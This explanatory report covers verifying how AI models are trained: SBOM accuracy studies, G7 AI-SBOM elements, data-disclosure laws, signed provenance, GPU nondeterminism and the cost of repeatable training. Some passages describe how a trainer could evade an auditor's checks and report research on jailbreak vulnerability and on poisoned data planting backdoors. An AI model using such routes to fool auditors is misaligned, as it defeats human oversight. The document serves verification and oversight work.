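Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2026), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, trace much of the disagreement to the files people give the tools. A programmer's own project file may ask for "any version between 1.2.1 and 1.5.3", so each tool has to guess which version the program uses. The installing software automatically writes a lock file, which records the exact version of everything it chose. Zhou and colleagues collected 2,414 projects in four languages and obtained lock files for about 1,900 of them. Given the lock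 files, two popular tools always agreed perfectly. Both also scored 100% for accuracy, but the scores were measured against the same lock files, so they show only that the tools can read a lock file correctly.

For training too, a list written automatically during the work is far better than one somebody reconstructs afterwards. Nobody can work out from the finished weights which documents a run used. If the training software didn't record them at the time, an AI developer filling in an SBOM would have to rely on memory and old plans.

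An accurate SBOM can still be a poor guide to safety. Zhou and colleagues fed their SBOMs to two programs that look for known vulnerabilities, and checked the warnings by hand for 16 projects. Only 9 of the 113 warnings were real. Most of the others concerned flawed code that a component contained but the project never ran.

The third study, published in July 2026, covers the SBOMs that GitHub, the largest host of open-source software, generates automatically. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined 10,000 popular projects in ten programming languages and found that none of the SBOMs met even the 2021 minimum, because they all left out the supplier. The share of projects whose SBOM gave a version for every top-level component ranged from 29.9% for Python to 98.8% for Swift. For components further down, the figure was 100%, because when GitHub's tool doesn't know a component's version, it leaves out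 everything that component depends on. An auditor who checked these lower-level components only for blank fields would find none, and would not know how much was missing.

### The G7's list for AI

Besides ordinary software, an AI system contains weights and data, which have no natural place in an ordinary SBOM. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a first outline of an SBOM for AI in June 2025, in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They followed it in May 2026 with a detailed list of minimum elements, which the French agency announced in ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The list, from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, contains fifty voluntary elements in seven clusters. In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan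 Lewis thinks they could help companies comply with parts of the EU's AI Act.

| Cluster (elements) | What the trainer or seller lists | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10) | Who wrote the SBOM, when and with what tool; the author's signature | Anyone can check the signature. It proves who signed and that nobody has changed the text since, but not that the text is true. |
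| System (9) | Components, flows of data, use of customers' data, intended purpose | A customer can see what kinds of input the system accepts, but has to believe the account of what happens to their data. |
| Models (13) | Name, hash of the weights, size, design, earlier models it derives from, training methods, licence | If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the hash and count the weights. If not, only an auditor with access can. Everyone has to believe the account of the training methods. |
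| Datasets (10) | Name, content, hash, origin, sensitivity, statistics, licence | An auditor who has the data can recompute the hash and statistics and search for sensitive material. Others have to believe all of it. |
| Infrastructure (2) | Software and hardware that the system needs in order to run | Outsiders have to believe it unless they can inspect the data centre. |
| Security (4) | Protective measures, certificates, links to lists of known flaws | Anyone can ask the issuer about a certificate, and testers can try to get past the filters. They have to believe the rest, such as who inside the company can reach the weights. |
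| Performance (2) | Security test scores, uptime, speed | Customers can measure speed and uptime and repeat any test that is public. They have to believe scores on private tests. |

For a frontier model with secret weights and data, customers can check the parts they could have observed anyway. An auditor with access can check a good deal more, above all the two hashes. The hash of the weights identifies the model that the SBOM describes, and the hash of a dataset serves as a commitment to the data. (The working group describes the second as a single hash over the dataset file, though the root of a Merkle tree would be more useful to an auditor.)

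As with any commitment, neither hash shows that this data produced those weights.

The elements also fit safety claims only loosely. No field covers what a developer removed from its data, so a claim to have removed every document about nerve agents would probably go in the description of how the developer prepared the dataset. For fine-tuning, the working group suggests naming the methods used and linking to documents such as a model card, which is a summary the developer writes. A developer could link to its own marketing instead. None of the fifty elements specifically calls for the training code, the random seed, the order of the data, the checkpoints or the machines that did the training, so an engineer couldn't repeat the run from even a complete AI SBOM.

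The agencies wrote the list to help companies track security flaws, and they state that an SBOM for AI is not enough on its own even for that.

### What the law makes trainers disclose about data

Two laws already require developers to describe their training data publicly, but in less detail than the G7 asks for. The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers name their large public datasets, describe other sources in general terms, and list the web domains they copied most from, which for a large company means the top 10% by volume. They give the amount of text only as a range, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". They also describe in general terms what they did to remove illegal content.

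California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary covers twelve points, including the sources or owners of the data, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them.

Companies have generally interpreted "high-level" loosely. OpenAI and Anthropic posted short documents under California's law that describe broad kinds of sources, such as public web pages, licensed material and user data, without naming individual datasets. xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. In Europe, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so it is too early to judge how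 strictly the Commission will enforce the summary requirement.

Neither law requires a hash, so a developer could publish a summary, change its account of the data a year later, and leave an auditor with nothing to compare. Owners of large websites have some independent evidence, because they can search their server logs for visits by a company's crawler, the program that copies web pages, and check whether the company's European summary lists their site. If it doesn't, they would have reason to question the company, but the omission wouldn't prove much. The company may have copied the pages without training on them, or the site may have fallen outside the top 10%.

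### Do mandates produce anything besides paperwork?

The case for mandates is that organisations do little about SBOMs without them. Two years before the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, 43% of respondents to ENISA's survey said it had significantly accelerated their spending on SBOM tools, and another 29% reported a moderate effect. Where suppliers have been left to provide SBOMs voluntarily, 39% of organisations never get one with the commercial software they buy, and another 39% rarely do.

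The argument against requiring SBOMs is that companies will produce whatever satisfies the rule and then ignore it. ENISA found that 28% of respondents, and 36% of large organisations, regarded SBOMs as a mandatory burden. Only 7% had fully closed the gap between producing SBOMs and using them. Wang and colleagues describe an "illusion of completeness" in which the six tools they tested always filled in the fields the formats require but often left out suppliers and licences.

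Both sides are partly right. Mandates get documents written, but the documents improve only if somebody uses them and complains about the errors. OMB objected to a form on which suppliers vouched for their own practices, and that objection applies equally to a training-data summary written in generalities. It is weaker against a rule that requires a trainer to record a hash before training starts, since this takes very little effort and an auditor can test the hash later.

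### From a list to evidence

CISA and its partners say that a signature on an SBOM shows where the list came from and that nobody has altered it. Their guidance does not cover whether the list is accurate and complete. To connect the list to the product, software developers have turned to signed provenance, a record of how a file was made that includes hashes of the inputs and outputs.

A system called in-toto, which began at New York University, applies this to each step in a chain. Whoever carries out a step signs the hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the project's owner signs a plan that sets out which steps must happen and who may perform them. For a model, the chain might look like this:

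filter: D_raw → D

pretrain: D → W_1

fine-tune: W_1, F → W_2

compress: W_2 → W_3

Here D_raw is the data as collected, D is what remains after filtering, F is the set of fine-tuning examples and W_3 is the set of weights customers use. The verifier checks the signatures, then checks that each step began with exactly the file the previous step produced. The records contain only hashes, so the verifier can do this without seeing the data or the weights.

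If the engineers train W_2 for an extra week and compress the result, the record of the compression will show an input that no earlier step produced, and the check will fail. This is an improvement on a list. But if the engineers instead run the extra week as part of the fine-tuning step and sign only the final weights, the check would pass. The check can catch the extra training only if the signer records what happened inside the step.

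SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that Google proposed in 2021, grades provenance by how hard it is to falsify. At level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service, rather than the developer, creates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and prevents the developers who use it from accessing its signing key. An early draft had a fourth level that encouraged reproducible builds, but the project left it out of version 1.0.

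Level 3 works well for a volunteer who builds software on GitHub, because the volunteer doesn't control GitHub. It carries over poorly to frontier training. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so a Google service would be signing statements about Google. A lab that rents its computers could ask the cloud company to sign, but some of the largest cloud companies own stakes in the labs they host. (Developers can also sign the finished weights, which tells users who released a model but nothing about how it came about.)

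### A sample AI SBOM

Suppose an imaginary company, Larkfield, releases a model called Heron 2 with an SBOM that uses the G7 elements and adds records of the training steps. In the table below, "declared" means that Larkfield's statement is the only evidence the reader has. "Signed" means that whoever ran the step signed a record of it, and "re-checkable" means that someone with access can independently recompute the answer. The hashes are shortened.

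| Line | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Heron 2, released 3 November 2026 | Declared |
| Hash of weights | 7be1…04, over 412 files in the listed order | Re-checkable by an auditor with the weights |
| Number of weights | 300 billion | Re-checkable by the same auditor |
| Earlier models used | None | Declared |
| Pretraining data | 11 trillion tokens, Merkle root c40d…9a | Re-checkable by an auditor with the data |
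| Data removed | Documents on making nerve agents | Declared, though an auditor can search the listed data for any that remain |
| Pretraining | Input c40d…9a, output 51f7…e2 | Signed by the cloud company |
| Safety fine-tuning | Inputs 51f7…e2 and 8a90…3c, output 7be1…04 | Signed by Larkfield, so little better than declared |
| Code version and random seed | 3fe2…b7; seed 1234 | Declared |
| Serving software | Heron Server 5.1 | Declared |
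| Score on a public security test | 91% | Re-checkable by any customer, for whichever model Larkfield is serving that day |

An auditor with full access can confirm what the data are and what the weights are. For the two lines that connect them, pretraining and safety fine-tuning, the auditor has to rely on signatures, and the signature for the more sensitive line is Larkfield's own. To check those lines independently, the auditor would have to repeat at least part of the training with the listed data, code and seed, and get the same hash.

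## Why do two runs of the same training recipe give different models?

An auditor who repeated Larkfield's training with the listed data, code and seed would probably get weights with a different hash, even if every line of the SBOM were true. Most of the reasons involve how computers round numbers.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers do the arithmetic of training in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100,000,000 it can represent only every eighth whole number, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 back down to 100,000,000. As a result,

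(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The same thing happens in longer sums. If a program starts at 100,000,000 and adds 1 eight times, the total is still 100,000,000. If it adds up the eight ones first, it gets 100,000,008. The computer rounded each addition correctly in both cases.

Training consists largely of long sums. Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products, and the gradient for each weight is a sum over all the examples in the batch. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 steps. GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, can do thousands of additions at once, so they can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing after ten rounds.

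The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the program. On an NVIDIA GPU, each thread first adds the numbers it holds, then groups of 32 threads combine their results, and then the groups combine theirs (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*). Using a different number of threads can change which numbers are added first, and so change the last digits of the total. The total repeats from run to run unless the order depends on timing or something changes how the work is divided.

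### From one chip to a whole cluster

Timing matters most in the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes the gradients. In attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others, many sections of the GPU add to the same totals. Standard software lets each section add its contribution as soon as it finishes, using atomic additions, which prevent sections from overwriting each other's work but don't fix the order. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, ran an identical backward pass ten times with the kind of attention that language models use. The largest deviation in the gradients averaged 0.00049, and it was zero when they forced a fixed order.

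Two runs may also use different programs for the same operation. A program that carries out one operation on a GPU is called a kernel, and there may be hundreds of versions of the same kernel that divide the work differently. Software called an autotuner times them and keeps the fastest. If two versions are nearly tied, a small fluctuation in the timing can change which one it picks, and therefore the order in which numbers are added. NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication chooses its kernels by rules that the company doesn't publish in full. Yang and colleagues add that a driver update can also change the results, because the driver sometimes does the final translation into machine code.

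The best kernel also depends on how many examples the GPU is handling. When a batch is small, software often cuts each long sum into pieces to keep the whole chip busy, so the result for one text can depend on what else is in the batch. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, put 32 general-knowledge questions to a model with 8 billion weights, first one at a time and then in groups of four. The model always chose its most likely next token, and the software was in its deterministic mode. Three of the 32 answers still changed. (This matters especially in reinforcement learning.)

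Frontier models don't fit on one GPU, so trainers have to divide the work among many. They can split individual matrix multiplications, give different examples to different GPUs, or split long texts into sections. Each method breaks sums into parts, and separate GPUs compute these parts and usually round them before combining them.

How much a model's output changes when the same work is divided among a different number of GPUs depends on the number format. BF16, a common 16-bit training format, keeps eight significant binary digits. MXFP4, a newer and cheaper 4-bit format, allows each number only the sizes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, multiplied by a scale that 32 neighbouring numbers share. Rhyner and colleagues ran the same untrained model on two GPUs and then on four, and counted how often its most likely next token changed. In MXFP4, 18 times more tokens changed than in BF16. In both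 formats, repeating the run on two GPUs gave identical results, so the changes came entirely from dividing the work differently.

One likely reason is the coarse rounding in 4-bit number formats. A value just under 5 rounds to 4 and a value just over 5 rounds to 6, so a tiny difference between runs can become a large one. Dividing the work differently can also change which 32 numbers share a scaling factor, and therefore how they are rounded. Developers are moving towards these formats to save money, which will make runs harder to repeat exactly unless they also change the arithmetic. For example, DeepSeek (2026) used a 4-bit format for part of its V4 models during the later stages of training.

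After the GPUs compute their pieces, they add them together over the network, a step called collective communication. The library that does this chooses a method based on the size of the message, the number of GPUs and how the network connects them. Each method can add the pieces in a different order. Changing the number of GPUs can also change how the software groups gradients before sending them.

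Another complication is that many large models contain many sub-networks, or experts, and send each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek's largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion for any one token. During the backward pass, several GPUs may write to the same area of memory at once, and where each GPU's data goes depends on which arrives first. DeepSeek had to fix these positions in advance to make its training deterministic. Rounding can also change which expert is chosen when two are nearly tied, sending the token through different weights.

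### Different makes of processor

Chips from different companies can give different results even if they add everything in the same order. To compute a × b + c, some programs round the product before adding c, and others use a fused multiply-add, which rounds only once at the end. With three significant decimal digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 is 0 if the processor first rounds 1.0201 to 1.02, and 0.0001 if it doesn't. Compilers make this choice differently for different chips.

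Processors also differ in how they handle very small numbers. In the 32-bit format, numbers closer to zero than about 10^−38 lose precision and are slow to compute with. Apple's GPUs treat them as exactly zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default, according to *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a small model so that outsiders could repeat any step on several types of chip. The paper also reports that the same random seed produces three different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, because each has its own random number generator. Two runs that draw different random numbers diverge immediately, before rounding differences can affect them.

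Different manufacturers' circuits for multiplying matrices also round intermediate results differently in low-precision formats. Rhyner and colleagues trained the same model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips, with the same starting weights and data in the same order. The loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, differed between the two runs from the first step onward. On web text, the median difference was 0.75% and the largest was 13.34%.

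Two chips from the same manufacturer can also produce different results. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same seed and software, and with deterministic settings switched on. The results still differed, partly because GPUs with different numbers of computing units split up the same multiplication differently.

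### Restarts, faults and human decisions

Even with perfect arithmetic, a large run would not be repeatable, because events such as machine failures also affect it. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, or about one every three hours. After a failure, training resumes from the last checkpoint, perhaps with a replacement machine or fewer machines than before.

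The restart can change the order of the data. Ordinary data-loading software gives each group of GPUs its own share of the documents, so changing the number of groups changes which documents share a batch. Donaghy and colleagues avoided this by defining a single sequence of text for the whole run and only then dividing it among the GPUs. To resume at the right place, their software saves how many documents it has taken from each source, how many times it has gone through each source, the state of the random-number generator, and any text left over from the last document.

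Unlike a machine that fails outright, a defective chip can produce wrong results without any error message, which is called silent data corruption. *TrainSDC* (2026) explains that the damage may appear later as a sudden jump in the loss, or stay hidden while it degrades the finished model. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports tests on real faulty machines. In pretraining, the loss stayed similar to that on a healthy machine, but the weights drifted away from the healthy machine's. Most fine-tuning runs also ended with similar performance, but on some machines the loss jumped, and in some cases this ruined the model.

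Because of silent corruption, an honest trainer's record may contain a step that no working computer can reproduce. If the trainer saved a hash after every step, an auditor could find the bad step and check that the next one follows from it. But the auditor would still have to decide whether the trainer had a faulty chip or had altered the weights and blamed a chip. It would be better for the trainer to catch the fault when it happens. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, introduced faults into the training of models with up to 1.3 billion weights. They found that detecting suspicious updates and recomputing the latest step limited the damage.

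Engineers also change the recipe during a run. Google reported in 2022 that the loss of its PaLM model spiked about twenty times during training. Each time, the engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data. A published recipe that lists only the planned data and settings would not reproduce PaLM. An auditor also could not tell an undisclosed change like this from one meant to hide something.

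The table sets out what a trainer would have to record for each source of difference.

| Source of difference | What the log has to record |
|---|---|
| Atomic additions | The order of every addition, which is far too much to store. In practice, the trainer has to use kernels with a fixed order and record their version. |
| Automatic choice of kernels | The kernel and settings used for each operation, and the versions of the libraries and drivers |
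| Batch size | How many examples each GPU processed at once, and which ones |
| Division of work | How many GPUs shared each sum, and which part each computed |
| Collective communication | The method, the network arrangement and the grouping of gradients |
| Expert routing | The order in which each expert's tokens arrived, or the rule that fixed it |
| Fused multiply-add | The type of chip, and the compiler's version and settings |
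| Very small numbers | Whether the software keeps them or treats them as zero |
| Random numbers | The generator, its seed and its state at each checkpoint |
| Data order after a restart | The position in every data source, the state of the shuffling and any leftover text |
| Hardware failure | The step at which the run stopped, the checkpoint it resumed from, and any change in machines or layout |
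| Silent data corruption | A hash of the training state after each step, which machine did which work, and any steps that the trainer recomputed |
| Engineers' interventions | What changed, at which step and why, including data skipped and steps thrown away |

Software can record most of this automatically, but engineers have to write down the reasons for their interventions themselves.

### How a tiny difference grows

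An error in the seventh digit would hardly matter if it stayed there, but every training step builds on the one before. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) describes training as the repeated application of one map, T:

w_{t+1} = T(w_t)

Suppose two runs start a distance d_0 apart, and each step stretches the gap by a small fraction r. After t steps the gap is

d_t = d_0 (1 + r)^t

If r is 1%, a gap of 5 × 10^−10 grows to 1 in about 2,150 steps. In real training, the growth rate varies, and the gap stops growing once the runs are about as far apart as two unrelated ones. But a large run has hundreds of thousands of steps, so even slow growth is enough to produce different models.

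Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured the effect in a small image classifier. They trained it twice deterministically, changing only one starting weight in the second run by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 points after three (roughly 300 steps).

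By the end of training the accuracies were almost equal, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but the models still differed. When Summers and Dinneen trained many copies with different starting weights, pairs disagreed on 10.7% of the test images on average. When they kept the starting weights the same and let only the GPU library's arithmetic vary, pairs disagreed on about 10.5%. So rounding alone made the models disagree about as often as new starting weights did. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes a similar test, in which multiplying a single weight by 1.001 early in training led to 5.14% disagreement, compared with 5.19% for different seeds.

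It made surprisingly little difference when the runs began to vary. Summers and Dinneen kept some runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, and the final models differed nearly as much as those from runs that varied from the start. A trainer therefore can't make training repeatable by controlling variation only early in training.

Language models behave in much the same way as the image classifiers. Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model in MXFP4 and, every 40 steps, changed how they divided the work. The loss began to differ from that of an uninterrupted run on one GPU just after the first change, and the difference later reached 4.2%. Yet overall quality can end up almost the same. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final losses of five language models with different starting weights and data orders had a standard deviation of only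 about 0.008.

### How differently the finished models behave

Models with similar average scores can still differ in ways that matter for safety. The best evidence is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it should refuse. The researchers took publicly available models with 1 billion weights, pretrained on 25 different datasets with three seeds each. They fine-tuned two copies of each model on the same safety examples, in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and measured how often each prompt succeeded.

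They then compared the models in pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models were vulnerable to the same prompts to the same degree. For one dataset, they also repeated the pretraining twice with the original seed.

| What the two models had in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, then fine-tuning in a different order | 0.985 |
| The same data and the same seed, but separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
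| The same data, but different seeds | 0.814 |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining run (average over all 25 datasets) | 0.779 |

Repeating the recipe with its original seed gave a model only slightly more like the original than using a new seed did. Two of these repeats used the same hardware and software, so they differed only because the GPUs' arithmetic varied, yet their correlation was just 0.851. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to such variation. When Chang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of twelve models with the same seeds but divided part of the work differently among GPUs, the weights changed but the vulnerabilities were practically identical.

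These differences affect the conclusions of a safety test. In a test of 91 ways to disguise a harmful request, the same one worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs pretrained separately on the same data. The figure was 67% for pairs that differed only in the order of fine-tuning. A verifier who retrained a model from its published recipe and tested the copy could therefore miss the original's worst weakness.

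The data accounted for 49% of the variation between models in how often they gave in overall, and the pretraining run accounted for 32%. A repeat run is therefore a better guide to a model's general level of safety than to its particular flaws.

These numbers call for caution because the models were tiny by frontier standards and the program that judged the answers often mistook refusals for compliance. Human labels on a sample of answers from four models showed the same pattern, but nobody knows whether the pattern holds for a model several hundred times larger. Finding out would require paying for the same pretraining run more than once.

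Even so, the results strengthen the case against Hatta's fallback of accepting a repeat that is close enough, because honest repeats can differ in behaviour as well as in weights. Donaghy and colleagues also cite research showing that a few poisoned documents can plant a backdoor. Requiring an exact match avoids the problem, but the trainer and verifier must first agree on what should stay the same.

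### Three grades of repeatability

The weakest grade of reproducibility is run-to-run repeatability, in which the same job on the same machines in the same arrangement gives the same bits. It requires every sum to have a repeatable order, which rules out ordinary atomic additions and kernels that change between runs. Layout invariance keeps the bits the same even when the work is divided differently, for example among four GPUs instead of two. The order of addition must not depend on the layout, or the sums must be exact so that order doesn't matter. Hardware invariance extends this to different types or makes of chip, which must also handle rounding, very small numbers and random numbers in the same way.

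A system can meet one grade of reproducibility without meeting the next. When Rhyner and colleagues compared two and four GPUs, the ordinary formats were repeatable from run to run but not layout-invariant. When they compared manufacturers, using an arrangement that split no sums between GPUs, AMD's and NVIDIA's chips each gave the same losses on one GPU as on four, but AMD's losses differed from NVIDIA's.

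For debugging, a lab mostly needs run-to-run repeatability. If the loss suddenly jumps, engineers can rerun the same steps to look for the cause, and if a rerun gives different bits, they have reason to suspect a faulty chip. DeepSeek gives this as a main reason for making its training deterministic. Layout invariance is a convenience here, letting engineers continue a run exactly after losing some machines or investigate a problem on a smaller cluster.

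The level of reproducibility an outside auditor needs depends on which machines it can use. An auditor with access to the trainer's cluster can manage with run-to-run repeatability, but must use as many GPUs as the original step did, in the same arrangement. With layout invariance, the auditor could replay the step more slowly on a few GPUs of the same type. An auditor with a different type of chip needs hardware invariance, and so might one who arrives years later, after the trainer has scrapped the original machines.

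The treaty partner has the strongest reason to insist on hardware invariance. If the trainer's chips contained a hidden function that altered the weights, a replay on the same chips could reproduce the alteration and match the trainer's weights exactly, much as in Thompson's attack.

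## What does it cost to make a large training run repeatable?

Making a training run repeatable on the same machines probably takes 2% to 20% more computing time. Getting bit-for-bit identical results on another company's chips, or with the work divided differently among GPUs, has so far added between 12% and several times the original computing time, and nobody has reported doing it on a frontier model.

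PyTorch, the software that most developers use to train models, has a setting for deterministic training. Yang and colleagues explain that it swaps in repeatable versions of operations where they exist and stops with an error where they don't. It guarantees repeatability only within one release of PyTorch on one platform, and it gives up some of the usual search for faster kernels. Trainers who want repeatability without losing too much speed therefore rewrite the slow parts themselves.

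### Repeating a run on the same machines

The most ambitious attempt described so far is DeepSeek's software for training its V4 models, which Yang and colleagues call deterministic from end to end. Much of the work went into the backward pass. To replace atomic additions in attention, DeepSeek gave each section of the GPU its own memory buffer, which no other section adds to. A later step adds up the buffers in a fixed order. The buffers take up memory, and combining them requires extra computation.

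The model's experts needed a different fix, because a token's place in memory depended on which GPU's data arrived first. In DeepSeek's system, each GPU sets the order of its own tokens before sending them, and each sender has a separate area of the receiving GPU's memory. Each token then lands in the same place every time, so the sums over an expert's tokens run in the same order.

DeepSeek also replaced NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication library with its own, which mostly avoids splitting long sums into pieces. The company reports that its version is at least as fast as the usual method in most major cases. It calls the overall overhead "minimal", which is too vague to use in a budget. Outsiders can't replay a training step to confirm that it repeats, because DeepSeek releases its weights but not its training data.

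FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, has a deterministic mode that fixes the order without private buffers, by making the sections take turns. Qiang and colleagues found that this mode cuts the speed of attention's backward pass by up to 37.9%. They attribute most of the slowdown to poor scheduling and propose DASH as a better schedule.

Suppose n sections of a GPU each have to contribute to n totals, and each contribution takes a time c to compute and a time r to add. If every section starts with the first total, they all finish computing together and then queue to add. The last section waits for the n − 1 others, so the job takes

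T_queue = n(c + r) + (n − 1)r

DASH staggers the work. Section 1 starts with total 1, section 2 with total 2, and so on. Each section then moves on to the next total, returning to the first after the last. No two sections need the same total at the same moment, so none of them waits:

T_staggered = n(c + r)

Each total still receives its contributions in a fixed order. With four sections, c = 3 and r = 1, the time falls from 19 units to 16.

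Language models lose more time to queuing than this example suggests. Each token attends only to earlier tokens, so some sections have far more work than others. The queue also forms again for each of the many attention heads in a layer, which compute attention separately. DASH also pairs long jobs with short ones, which in theory nearly halves the time. On real GPUs, it made the backward pass at most 1.28 times as fast, partly because the sections take time to signal to one another.

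Over a whole language model layer, the gain was 2% to 10%. Qiang and colleagues, two of whom work at ByteDance, say the average of about 5% matches their internal experience of training on thousands of GPUs. These gains are all relative to FlashAttention-3's slow deterministic mode, so they show that the overhead can shrink but not how much remains.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead by training a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, first normally and then with deterministic attention, fixed matrix kernels and a fixed communication method. Each step took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. Attention caused nearly all of the slowdown, which grew with text length because attention makes up a larger share of the work on longer texts. Its backward pass slowed by 23% to 82%. Fixing the matrix kernels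 added about 0.8%, and fixing the communication added almost nothing.

Making training repeatable in Megatron Core, NVIDIA's software for training very large models, reportedly adds 2% overhead. Rhyner and colleagues take the figure from a 2026 paper by Aithal and colleagues, who tested 8-bit and 4-bit number formats. Repeat runs are guaranteed to match bit for bit only when they use the same setup, so changing the number of GPUs can still change the result.

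Some trainers already accept overhead like this for their own benefit. DeepSeek did so to find bugs, and Qiang and colleagues say that deterministic training is becoming standard practice in the industry. If a regulator asked these trainers for run-to-run repeatability, they would already be bearing the overhead.

### Why tensor parallelism is the hard case

The test on the 7-billion-weight model used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores a share of the weights and fetches the rest when it needs them, so each matrix multiplication still happens on one GPU. Most frontier runs face a further difficulty because they usually add tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix multiplications among the GPUs in a server. The GPUs then have to add their partial results together repeatedly in every layer.

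The fastest way to add numbers from different GPUs on NVIDIA's servers is to let the switch that connects the GPUs do the adding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this method stopped giving repeatable results when the GPUs exchanged more than 128 megabytes at a time. Two other methods gave repeatable results but reduced communication speed by 64% and 89%. They estimate that even the faster of the two could add 6–10% to the time of each training step.

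They also estimate that a 100-megabyte exchange would take about 0.6 milliseconds at the slower speed. The GPUs could do other work in the meantime, so training might slow down only slightly. But the problem starts only at larger sizes, so the example is weak evidence, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured the effect on a full training step. They propose a special program that would add numbers across the eight GPUs of one server in a fixed order. It looks feasible because the number of GPUs and the size of the messages never change during a run, but they have not built it. Communication between servers was already repeatable with the standard settings at every size they tried, in tests on two servers.

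Adding numbers in a fixed order does not have to be slow in principle, because adding them in pairs takes no more rounds when the pairs are always the same. Yang and colleagues built a fixed order into Triton, a language for writing GPU programs. Of the 27 kernels they tested, 19 ran within 10% of their usual speed, and five of those were faster than before. They also wrote a checker that identifies which versions of a kernel give identical bits, so the autotuner can choose the fastest one without changing the result.

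Software for running finished models has improved in a similar way. Hatta reports that the overhead of one method for making a model's answers repeatable fell from about 61.5% to 34.35% after a second team tuned it. Hatta concludes that bit-exact repetition of large models is a "tractable engineering problem", and the evidence supports that for repeat runs on the same machines.

### Making the order irrelevant

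A fixed order is harder to keep when the layout changes, because four GPUs split a sum differently from two. If only the number of GPUs that process separate examples changes, the overhead can be small. Rhyner and colleagues cite EasyScale, a 2023 system that handles this case with a reported overhead of less than 1%. But its overhead across different types of GPU was 236% in tests on image-recognition models.

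Their own method, CertiSum, avoids the problem by making the order of addition irrelevant. It works with the 4-bit format MXFP4, in which each number is a multiple of one half times a shared scale that is a power of two. Every product in a sum is therefore a whole-number multiple of a small common unit.

GPUs add up these products in the 32-bit format, which can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216. If a running total never goes beyond that, no addition has to round, and every order gives the same answer. Write a_k and b_k for the numbers in the two rows that the GPU multiplies together, measured in those small units. The condition is

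T = Σ |a_k b_k| < 2^24

The bars remove minus signs, so the condition covers every partial total as well as the final one. When all the scales are equal, the whole numbers go up to 12 and each product up to 144. A sum of 4,096 products can then reach at most 589,824, safely below the limit. When some scales are much larger than others, the common unit is small compared with the largest products, and the sum may exceed the limit.

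For each matrix multiplication, CertiSum goes through the following steps:

1. While converting the numbers to 4 bits, the GPU records three facts about each row: the total of the absolute values (L), the largest absolute value (M) and the sum of the squares (Q).
2. The GPU multiplies the matrices in the normal, fast way.
3. For each result, it checks whether the smallest of L_a × M_b, M_a × L_b and √(Q_a × Q_b) is below 2^24. T can't be larger than any of these, so if the check passes, the fast result is exact and CertiSum keeps it.
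4. If the check fails, the GPU tries two stricter estimates of T, which take longer to compute.
5. If those fail too, it calculates the result again without rounding, for example with 64-bit numbers or very long whole numbers.
6. When several GPUs share a sum, they keep their partial totals exact until they have combined them, and only then round.

The last step matters because early rounding can permanently lose information. If one GPU holds 16,777,217 and another holds −16,777,216, the true total is 1. Rounding the first number to the 32-bit format gives 16,777,216, so the total becomes 0.

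CertiSum also groups numbers into sets of 32 that share a scale, based on their position in the whole matrix, so dividing the matrix among more GPUs doesn't change the scales. Operations outside the large sums, such as exponentials, need identical definitions on every chip. For some of these operations, the researchers gave both chips the same lookup tables.

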